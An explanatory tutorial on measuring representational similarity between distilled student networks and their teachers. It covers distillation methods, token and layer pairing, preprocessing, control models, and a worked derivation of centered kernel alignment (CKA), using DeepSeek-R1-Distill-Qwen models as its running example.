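# Comparing Teacher and Student Networks with Representational Similarity Measures and Crosscoders

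## What it means to compare a teacher and a student network

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is usually to get a network that is cheaper to run. People mostly judge the student by its outputs, counting how many test questions it answers correctly.

Comparing the two networks internally means comparing how they represent inputs. A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units, and every unit produces a number (its activation) for every input. A layer's activations together form its representation of the input. Similarity scores, the matching of individual features and crosscoders (which learn one list of features for several models at once) are all tools for finding out whether the student represents inputs as the teacher does. This matters because a student could reach the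 teacher's answers in a different way, and it might then give different answers from the teacher on inputs that nobody tested.

### Four forms of distillation

The classic form matches output probabilities. A classifier ends with a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, divide the scores by a "temperature" $T$ first:

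$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ these are the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so the tiny probabilities of the wrong answers become big enough to influence training. These probabilities are useful because they show which wrong answers are more plausible than others. In the paper's example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs, it made 74. Hinton and his co-authors then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they raised the student's bias term for the class "3", it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly.

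A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, its prefix, so the matching happens at every token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at a prefix $c$ as

$$-\sum_a q(a\mid c)\,\log \pi(a\mid c),$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi$ the student's. The sum runs over a vocabulary that both models must share. With the teacher held fixed, a student that minimises this loss also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

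Another form matches hidden states, the activations of layers between input and output. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, take a middle layer of the teacher, $u(x)$, and a middle layer of the student, $v(x)$, and penalise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(x) - r(v(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

The extra map $r$ is a regressor trained along with the student, and it is needed because the student's layer is usually narrower than the teacher's. The penalty applies to the output of $r$, so the teacher's layer only has to be predictable from the student's. This is a weaker requirement than having the two layers resemble each other. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, compared with 90.18% for its teacher of about 9 million.

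Both of these forms need access to the teacher's probabilities or hidden states, which *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls white-box access. The owner of a commercial model often lets outsiders see only its text. Developers then usually fine-tune the student (train an existing model further) on responses that the teacher wrote, treating each token as the correct answer. This method works just as well when the developer owns the teacher. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with their reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and added no reinforcement learning afterwards.

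However, a student trained on teacher text only practises continuing someone else's words, while in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake early in a mathematical solution, the teacher's solution no longer shows how to go on from there. According to a result on imitation learning that Song and Zheng cite, a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own path can, in the worst case, lead to a total error of order $\epsilon n^2$ over $n$ steps.

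On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the response. The teacher scores every token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at the prefixes the student reached. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted it. The method usually needs the teacher's probabilities, although *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes an adversarial variant that needs only text.

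Of these four forms, only hidden-state matching directly constrains the student's inner layers. The training objectives of the other three depend only on outputs, so researchers have to measure whether the two networks' representations agree.

### The running example, and two kinds of distilled pair

The examples throughout use two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose names end with their approximate number of parameters in billions. The smaller model has a width of 1536, meaning that a layer's representation has 1536 units, and the larger has a width of 3584. Both descend from the Qwen2.5 family, and the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and a table of model shapes in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) list 28 layers for both the 1.5B and the 7B model. Because the two models have different widths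 but the same depth, we can see the problems that width causes without a difference in depth complicating them.

The 7B model became the 1.5B model's teacher only after both had been released, when Yu and colleagues used the two in an on-policy experiment. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the released 1.5B model scores 28.9% on a single attempt and the 7B model scores 55.5%. Both are among the six models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger network whose base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on any one token. The 1.5B model began as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the 7B model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The released models can therefore resemble each other because they came from the same model family and were trained on the same text, without either having imitated the other.

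The phrase "distilled pair" hides a similar trap, because researchers use it for two different comparisons. One sets the student beside its teacher and asks how alike they are. The other sets the distilled student beside the starting student, the same network before distillation, and asks what distillation changed. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, make the second comparison. They look at distilled Qwen models next to the models these grew out of, and DeepSeek-R1 enters only as the source of some of the text that they feed to both. Yu and colleagues put three models side by side: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. (In their experiment the starting student is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B itself, already a product of distillation. In the original work of Guo and colleagues it was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.)

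Comparing a distilled student with its teacher isn't enough to show whether distillation made them more similar, because they may have been just as similar beforehand. Comparing the student before and after distillation isn't enough either, since it can change a great deal without becoming more like the teacher.

### The activation matrix

Nearly every tool starts from an activation matrix, which records the activations of one layer of a model on $N$ inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. For language models, a row usually stands for a token in its context. In the running example, 10,000 tokens would give a 10,000 × 1536 matrix for the 1.5B model and a 10,000 × 3584 matrix for the 7B model.

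We cannot compare the two matrices by subtracting one from the other, because the second has 2048 columns with no counterpart in the first. Padding the smaller matrix with zeros would make subtraction possible, but the result would be meaningless because nothing connects unit 17 of one model with unit 17 of the other.

Equal widths do not rescue the idea. Take a layer of two units and three inputs:

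$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{swapped}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{rotated}}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.71&0.71\\-0.71&0.71\\0&1.41\end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix is the first with its columns swapped. Renumbering a network's units, along with the weights that read from them, doesn't change the function the network computes, yet $A - A_{\text{swapped}}$ is far from zero. The third matrix is the first rotated by 45 degrees, and almost all of its entries are different. In all three matrices, the first two inputs are 1.41 apart and each is exactly 1 from the third, because changing the axes in these ways doesn't change how the inputs are arranged relative to each other.

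Researchers can compare the outputs of a teacher and a student directly because each output column has a fixed meaning, such as the probability of "cat" or "dog". For example, the Qwen2.5 models share a vocabulary, so a researcher can compare the output probabilities of the 1.5B and 7B models token by token. Hidden units have no such fixed meanings, so they can't be matched across models in the same way.

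A distilled student and the student it started from are an exception. They have the same shape, and distillation began from the starting student's weights, so their columns correspond to a fair degree and subtraction makes sense. Yu and colleagues found that their students' activations before and after on-policy distillation differed by only 7 to 12% of their norm (the length of the activation vector).

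### Which differences a measure should ignore

A similarity measure therefore needs a rule for which differences to ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, state this rule in terms of transformations: a measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying that transformation to either activation matrix leaves the score unchanged.

| Transformation | New matrix | What it preserves between inputs | What then counts as "the same" |
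|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | $RP$, with $P$ reordering columns | Distances and angles | The same units in a different order |
| Rotation (reflections included) | $RQ$, with $Q^{\top}Q=I$ | Distances and angles | The same arrangement of inputs, whichever units carry it |
| Uniform scaling | $aR$, with $a>0$ | Angles, and the ratios of distances | The same arrangement at another size |
| Any invertible linear map | $RA$, with $A$ invertible | In general, neither distances nor angles | The same information for a linear readout, however stretched |

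Every permutation is also a rotation in this broad sense, and every rotation or uniform scaling is also an invertible linear map, so a measure that is invariant to the last row of the table is also invariant to every row above it. Translation adds the same vector to every row of the activation matrix, which doesn't change the distances between those rows. Researchers commonly remove it beforehand by subtracting each column's mean.

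Researchers disagree about which differences between representations a similarity measure should ignore. One view is that it should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next layer, if it is linear, could undo the map and leave the network's behavior unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) instead recommends ignoring only rotation and uniform scaling. One reason it gives is that training is sensitive to stretching, so applying an arbitrary linear map can change how a network learns.

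The other, more damaging reason is that when a layer has more units than there are inputs, some invertible map will turn almost any activation matrix into any other. With 1,000 inputs, both layers of the running example have more units than inputs, so a measure invariant to invertible maps would give them a perfect score whatever they contained. This objection seems decisive for small samples and wide layers. CKA, the most widely used of the scores, follows the 2019 recommendation.

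Rotating a representation can change information that matters. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which a designer has given each axis a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". If we want to compare those axes, a measure that ignores rotation discards the relevant information.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can't tell from the distance between two inputs which property sets them apart, so they look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one recognisable property of the input. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. For instance, Yu and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the word "Wait" in a model's reasoning. The assumption that features are single directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Baek and Tegmark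 note possible exceptions, including features that form circles and take up more than one dimension.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. For example, two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit in the same plane at 120 degrees to one another, though they interfere somewhat whenever more than one is active. Under this hypothesis, most features are spread over several units, and any single column of the activation matrix is a mixture of features.

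A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the mixture. It takes an activation vector $a$ from one layer, computes a long list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad a' = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training keeps $a'$ close to $a$ while penalising feature activations, so only a few entries of $f$ are above zero on any one token. Each column of the decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of one feature. The dictionary has many more features than the layer has units. Baek and Tegmark used 32,768 features in their crosscoder, which extends the same design to several models. The smallest of those models has a width of 1536, which gives about 21 features per unit. Training separate SAEs on two models brings back the earlier problem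 with columns, because feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other.

### Outputs, geometry and computation

A student network can be like its teacher in at least three ways. The two can give the same outputs. Their layers can have similar geometry, meaning that the same inputs are close together or far apart in both networks. They can also compute their outputs in the same way.

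Similar outputs are weak evidence that two models are alike in other ways. Klabunde and colleagues point out that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, and that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy. Song and Zheng cite evidence that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style of answering and still lack the competence behind it. But if two models clearly disagree in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the disagreement. A high similarity score between two models that behave differently is therefore a reason to suspect the score or look at another layer.

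Two networks can have similar representational geometry even if they compute their answers differently. For example, a student might memorise the multiplication table while its teacher multiplies digit by digit. At some layer, both may place questions with the same product close together, so a geometric score would rate them as similar there, even though they reached that layer by completely different steps. A layer can also carry information that no later layer reads, which raises or lowers the score without affecting the answer.

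Lindsey and colleagues distinguish these levels in their history of the field. Benchmarks compare behaviour, scores such as SVCCA compare entire representations, and finer-grained work compares individual neurons and features and the circuits that connect them. Lindsey and colleagues trace the term "model diffing" to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. The analogy is with software, where a reviewer reads only the changes since the last version. To compare computation, an experimenter has to go beyond reading activations and change something inside the network, for instance by deleting a feature, to see whether the output changes.

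## Choosing inputs, layers and control models

Before computing a similarity score, a researcher has to build an activation matrix for each network. The score can change depending on which inputs they use, which tokens and layers they pair, and how they preprocess the activations. They also need control models, because a score of 0.8 between a student and its teacher means little without the score an undistilled student would get against the same teacher.

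### Inputs

Two models can look similar on one set of inputs and different on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Both the range of the similarity scores and their pattern across pairs of models vary with the dataset. Scores are fairly stable for pairs with very high or very low average similarity and vary most for pairs in between, so a middling score from a single dataset is the least reliable.

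The inputs should draw on what the student learned from the teacher. In the running example, the models trained on reasoning text, so encyclopedia articles would mostly test what both models inherited from the Qwen2.5 family. Mathematical problems with worked solutions are a better choice. A second set of ordinary prose can show whether the similarity is confined to reasoning.

For language models, the source of the text also matters. In *Latent-MOPD*, a method for on-policy distillation from several teachers, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with six possible teachers. The 1.5B model answered 192 prompts, split equally among mathematics, code and logic, and every model then processed its answers. This suits on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text. If each model had written its own answers, the rows of the matrices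 would not have corresponded.

A poorly chosen mix of inputs can produce a high score for almost any pair of models. Klabunde and colleagues describe evidence that similarities between representations in early layers largely reflect similarities between the inputs, so models that work differently can still appear similar in those layers. For example, if half the inputs are Python code and half are Chinese prose, any two competent models will probably separate the halves, and that split alone will raise the score. Researchers can avoid this by also computing the score within each kind of input, as Fang and colleagues did for their three domains.

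*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that 10,000 diverse images are enough to estimate linear CKA on a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. We can't apply that number directly to tokens, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and aren't independent. Fang and colleagues had 24,568 rows but only 192 prompts, so they were right to resample whole prompts when estimating uncertainty.

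### Keeping every token or averaging

A text of 200 tokens gives 200 activation vectors per layer. The researcher can keep them all as separate rows, keep only the last one, or average them into a single row.

Averaging vectors over tokens often raises the similarity score. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) fed English sentences and their Italian translations to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and measured how well a sentence's nearest neighbours in one language predicted those in the other. Averages over many tokens gave better predictions than the last token alone or the concatenated token vectors. The researchers suggest that averaging removes information about position, which has little to do with meaning. They also left out the last two tokens of each sentence because these were consistently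 punctuation and made unrelated sentences look alike.

However, a higher score isn't necessarily a better measurement. Removing positional information makes sense when comparing English with Italian, because their word order differs, but a teacher and a student read the same words in the same order. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) adds that we can't tell from a gain from averaging whether one stretch of the text produced it or the combination did.

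Averaging can also hide differences between the models. Suppose the teacher's activations on two tokens are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, while the student's are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The activations differ on both tokens, but both averages are $(0.5, 0.5)$. If two models differ only on the last token of a 200-token story, their averages differ by only 1/200 of that difference.

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, with its 6-layer student DistilGPT-2, using averages over 1,000 short stories. The averaged scores did not reveal that the student had lost its teacher's ability to work out which of two people receives an object, but separate tests did. Keeping individual tokens is therefore the safer default, with averaging reserved for questions about whole texts.

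### Pairing tokens when the tokenizers differ

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. If both models use the same tokenizer, as they do in the running example, the tenth row of one matrix corresponds to the tenth row of the other. If they use different tokenizers, the rows stop corresponding as soon as one tokenizer splits a word that the other keeps whole.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solve this by matching text instead of positions. Their algorithm walks through both token sequences and widens a window of tokens until the two windows spell the same thing. Take the text "in 1989 prices", which model A cuts into "in", "1989" and "prices", and model B into "in", "198", "9" and "prices". After skipping spaces and special tokens, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

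1. It compares "in" with "in". They match, so it keeps both activations and moves on.
2. It compares "1989" with "198", which don't match.
3. It extends the window whose text is shorter, here model B's, giving "198" + "9". The two windows now match.
4. It keeps the activation of the last token in each window: "1989" for model A and "9" for model B. It discards the activation at "198".
5. It compares "prices" with "prices" and keeps both.

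Each model now has three rows. Using the last token ensures that both models have read the same text, since at "198" model B has not yet seen the final digit. Jiralerspong and Bricken only hope that this one activation captures the whole window, so the results are worth checking on single-token windows.

In tests on 1,000 texts per model pair, the algorithm aligned 992 texts for Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. When no window matches, the algorithm stops and returns only what it has aligned so far, losing the rest of the text. Most failures were chat transcripts, often with curly quotation marks or emoji. The loss is small overall, but it would matter in a study of chat behaviour or emoji.

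*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) uses a similar pairing during training. It finds chunks of tokens that cover the same text and compares hidden states at the ends of the chunks. It also describes tokenization bias, a problem that text matching doesn't remove. If a tokenizer has a token for "World", then the token "Worl" implies that the next letter is not "d". A model with another tokenizer may have read the same letters without receiving that information.

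### Pairing layers

If a student has 6 layers and its teacher has 12, there are several ways to pair their layers. Same-index pairing matches layer 0 with layer 0, layer 1 with layer 1, and so on. This leaves the upper half of the teacher out of the comparison and pairs the student's last layer, which feeds the output, with a layer only halfway through the teacher.

Pairing by relative depth matches the first and last layers of the six-layer student to those of the twelve-layer teacher and spaces the rest evenly. With layers counted from 0, student layer $d$ matches teacher layer $g = \tfrac{11}{5}d$, which gives 0, 2.2, 4.4, 6.6, 8.8 and 11. These values must be rounded to whole numbers, and the pairing depends on the rounding. Another reasonable rule matches the fraction of layers completed. The student has completed a sixth of its layers after one layer, and the teacher after two, so $g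 = 2d+1$.

| Student layer | Same index | Relative depth, rounded down | Relative depth, rounded to nearest | Fraction of layers completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's formula for pairing teacher and student layers by relative depth rounds down. However, the pairs they list for CKA are rounded to the nearest layer, while another of their analyses uses the rounded-down pairs. Researchers should therefore list the pairs they used as well as the rule. The choice between same-index and relative-depth pairing matters more than the rounding. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka switched from same-index to relative-depth pairing, their CKA score for the student's last layer more than doubled.

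Neither rule takes account of how the student was made. DistilGPT-2 started with a copy of every other teacher layer, and the student in *Knowledge distillation for fast and accurate DNA sequence correction* (2022) started with teacher layers 1, 2, 4 and 6. In hidden-state matching, training ties specific student layers to specific teacher layers. *RAIL-KD* (2021) describes two earlier schemes for a 6-layer student of a 12-layer teacher, one tying student layers 1–5 to teacher layers 7–11 and the other to teacher layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that the choice of layers makes little difference to distillation, even when the order is reversed. If a student was trained with the order reversed, pairing layers by relative depth would compare the wrong ones, and the low scores could be mistaken for a failure of distillation.

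A full grid scores every student layer against every teacher layer, so there is no need to guess which layers correspond. This takes $6 \times 12 = 72$ scores here and $28 \times 28 = 784$ in the running example. If the student has compressed its teacher's processing into fewer steps, the high scores should form a slanted band across the grid. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the maximum of many scores tends to be high even for unrelated models, and more so for deeper ones. It is therefore better to publish the whole grid than only its best score, and to choose the layer pairs for the main claim in advance.

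### Preprocessing

Centering (subtracting each column's mean) is standard for CKA, because a large constant offset could otherwise dominate the comparison.

Multiplying all of a model's activations by one number doesn't affect CKA, but it does affect methods that add up errors across models, such as crosscoders. If one model's activations are ten times larger, its squared errors can be a hundred times larger, and training will mostly reduce that model's errors. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale each model so that its median activation vector has length $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two widths. For the running example this is $\sqrt{(1536+3584)/2} \approx 50.6$. Unlike this rescaling, standardising each column (dividing it by its own standard deviation) changes the relative distances between inputs, so it can also change CKA.

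The harder problem is that a few units in some language models take enormous values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a close relative of the smaller model in the running example, compared with maximum values of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Suppose that two inputs differ by 8,000 on one unit and by 10 on each of the other 1,535. The first unit then supplies 99.8% of the squared distance between them, so a score based on distances will reflect almost nothing else. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to three units often dominated such measures, and that these weren't the units that mattered most for the model's behaviour. They also found that standardising corrected the problem.

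Researchers have since used other remedies. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five columns with the highest variance before computing CKA. Its two matrices come from the same model, so it can remove the same five columns from both, whereas a teacher and a student need separate selections. Fang and colleagues set to zero the 1% of units with the largest average activations in each model and layer, which meant 15 units in the 1.5B models and 36 in the 7B models. This raised their lowest scores between the student and the 7B teachers from about 0.12 to at least 0.43. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead drop a token from the training loss if its activation vector is more than twice the median length. In Qwen3-8B, some vectors were up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token.

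You can't safely assume from a model's name whether it needs this treatment. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the directions that represent negation in different languages. In that comparison, a single unit inflated the similarity in two Gemma models, while removing the largest unit from Qwen and Llama models changed the average by at most 0.002. That result concerns extracted directions, so the raw activations of Qwen models may still have the problem. It is sensible to report the score with and without the extreme units, because a conclusion that holds in only one version depends on those few units.

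### Control models

The most basic control is the starting student, scored against the teacher on the same inputs and layers. Without it, similarity that was already there could be mistaken for an effect of distillation. This is a risk for the running example and for DistilGPT-2, which began with half of its teacher's layers. Subtracting the starting student's score from the distilled student's score gives the change in similarity, which is the quantity of interest.

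That change still might not come from the teacher, because any further training on the same task could have caused it. Training a student of the same architecture on the same data without the teacher shows how much of the change comes from the data and the task. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018) uses this control with canonical correlation, and *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) uses it with CKA. For a student fine-tuned on its teacher's text, the equivalent control would be a copy of the starting student fine-tuned on the same amount of text from another source.

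Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, add a stricter control. They keep the distillation loss but replace the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. This separates the general effect of softer targets from knowledge transferred from the teacher. The students trained on these uniform targets often improved the most in accuracy and loss, although they had learned nothing from a teacher. The researchers therefore say that knowledge has transferred only when the distilled student is significantly more similar to the teacher than both kinds of control student are. They compared outputs, but the same design works for layers.

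Training results also depend on chance, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Training students with several random seeds helps avoid mistaking a lucky run for an effect of distillation, and Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ten students per teacher for each setting. Replicates also provide a baseline for the similarity between student and teacher. *Knowledge distillation for fast and accurate DNA sequence correction* compares its student with both the teacher and a replicate of the student. If two replicates score only 0.85 with each other, a score of 0.83 with the teacher is not evidence that the student failed to learn the teacher's representation.

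Finally, the researcher can shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that the student's activations for one input are paired with the teacher's for another. The resulting score is the null baseline, and only a score above it can count as evidence of similarity. Gröger and colleagues note that the method assumes that, if the models were unrelated, the true pairing would look like a random one. Shuffling individual tokens can break this assumption because tokens from one text depend on each other, so it is safer to use one token per text or to swap whole texts of equal length. Shuffling also can't show how much similarity early layers inherit from the inputs, because it destroys that similarity too. The student trained without the teacher is a better control for this.

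### What a report should state

The checklist below sets each item beside what Fang and colleagues reported for their comparison, which they made before distillation began.

| State | Example from Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which models, at which stage of training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the starting student; three 1.5B and three 7B teachers |
| The inputs and who wrote them | The starting student's answers to 192 prompts, 64 per domain |
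| What a row is, and how many there are | One token; up to 128 random positions per answer, 24,568 in all |
| How tokens pair up | Same positions, since the models share a tokenizer |
| The layer pairs and the exact point of measurement | Outputs of blocks 1–28, same index; the last one before the final normalisation |
| Preprocessing, in order | Full widths; columns centered; a second version with the top 1% of units set to zero before centering |
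| The measure and the numerical precision | Linear CKA, computed in 32-bit numbers from a 16-bit run of the models |
| How the uncertainty was estimated | 200 resamplings of whole prompts |
| The control models and the null baseline | The starting student; a comparison after distillation would need the other controls too |

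## Computing and reading centered kernel alignment (CKA)

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the extent to which two layers represent the same inputs as similar. For each layer, we make a table of the similarity between its representations of every pair of inputs. CKA is the agreement between the two tables, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Building and comparing the tables

Take four inputs and three patterns of activation across them:

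| Input | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The patterns a, b and c each sum to zero, have the same size, and are uncorrelated with one another. Suppose the student's layer has two units, which carry a and b, and the teacher's layer has two, which carry a and c. The layers then share one of their two features.

The first step is to measure the similarity of two inputs by their dot product: multiply their activations unit by unit and add up the results. The student represents input 1 as $(1,1)$ and input 4 as $(-1,-1)$, so their similarity is $-2$. If $X$ is the student's activation matrix and $Y$ the teacher's, the full tables are $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$:

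$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-2&0\\0&2&0&-2\\-2&0&2&0\\0&-2&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

In the student, the opposite of input 1 is input 4. In the teacher, it is input 3.

The second step is to center each table. From every entry we subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole table:

$$K'_{ij}=K_{ij}-\bar K_{i\cdot}-\bar K_{\cdot j}+\bar K_{\cdot\cdot}$$

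This has the same effect as subtracting each column's mean from the activation matrix beforehand, and it leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, as Alvarez (2026) shows in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. Centering changes nothing in the example because the patterns already sum to zero. But if the first unit of both networks gave a value 10 higher on every input, the uncentered tables would agree at 0.9999 purely because of the offset. Centering would restore the agreement to its value without the offset.

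The last step is to multiply the two centered tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K'_{ij}L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K'^{\,2}_{ij}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L'^{\,2}_{ij}}}$$

In the example, only the diagonal entries are nonzero in both tables, so the products of matching entries add up to $4\times(2\times2)=16$. The squared entries of each table add up to 32, so CKA is $16/(\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{32})=0.5$. If we write each table out as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*.

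### Layers of different width

Both tables have one row and one column per input, regardless of how many units each layer has. This lets CKA compare layers of different widths. It also means that CKA needs no learned map between student and teacher of the kind FitNets uses, as Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) note in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*.

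There is a second way to write the same number. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are centered,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix $X^{\top}Y$ holds the dot product of every student unit with every teacher unit, taken over the inputs. In the example, its only nonzero entry is a with a, which is 4. Squaring it gives 16, and the denominator is again $\sqrt{32}\,\sqrt{32}$. So comparing inputs within each network and comparing units across the networks lead to the same score. The second form also shows why the score can't be negative, since its numerator is a sum of squares.

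For language models, the second form usually takes less memory and compute. With the 24,568 tokens that Fang and colleagues used, each similarity table would have about 604 million entries. In the running example, $X^{\top}Y$ has $1536\times3584$ entries, about 5.5 million, regardless of the number of tokens.

CKA can compare layers of different widths, but extra units still affect the score. If the teacher has three units carrying a, b and c, and the student has two carrying a and b, CKA is 0.82. The teacher has everything the student has, but it also separates inputs by c, which lowers the score. Duplicate units also affect it. If the teacher instead has one unit carrying a and one carrying c, its score with the same student is 0.5. Adding a second copy of a raises the score to 0.63, although the copy adds no information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated and redundant features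 among the things that change a raw CKA score.

The formulas also show why rotation and uniform scaling don't change CKA. If $Q$ is a rotation, $(XQ)(XQ)^{\top}=XX^{\top}$, so the table is identical. Multiplying all of $X$ by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Stretching a single direction does change the score.

### How CKA weights directions by their variance

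Multiply pattern a by 10 in both networks and leave b and c alone. The student still has a and b, the teacher still has a and c, and half of their features still differ. The first rows of the two tables are now

$$K_1=(101,\;99,\;-99,\;-101),\qquad L_1=(101,\;99,\;-101,\;-99),$$

which are almost the same. In the second form of the formula, the dot product of a with itself is now 400 instead of 4, so

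$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{400^2}{400^2+4^2}=\frac{160{,}000}{160{,}016}\approx0.9999.$$

A factor as large as 10 isn't necessary. Doubling a is enough to raise the score from 0.5 to 0.94.

The general rule follows from splitting each layer into its principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary most, second most and so on. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the student's $i$-th component, up to a constant, and $u_i$ its pattern over the inputs, scaled to length 1. Let $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ be the same quantities for the teacher. Then

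$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CKA weights each match between a student direction and a teacher direction by the product of their variances. In the stretched example, the match on a has a weight of $400\times400$. A match between b and c would have a weight of only $4\times4$, so its absence hardly lowers CKA.

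CKA can therefore be close to 1 even when many small directions differ. If two layers share one direction with 50% of the variance, and the other half is spread evenly over fifty directions that have no counterpart in the other network, CKA is $0.25/(0.25+50\times0.0001)\approx0.98$. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on recordings of brain activity in monkeys by replacing one principal component at a time with noise of the same variance. The drop in CKA between the original and altered data grew with the square of the component's variance, as the formula predicts.

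The same weighting can make similar layers look different. If the student has features a and b, and the teacher has a, b and a version of c that is 10 times larger, their CKA is only 0.014, even though the teacher has both of the student's features at the same scale. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations also lowers their CKA.

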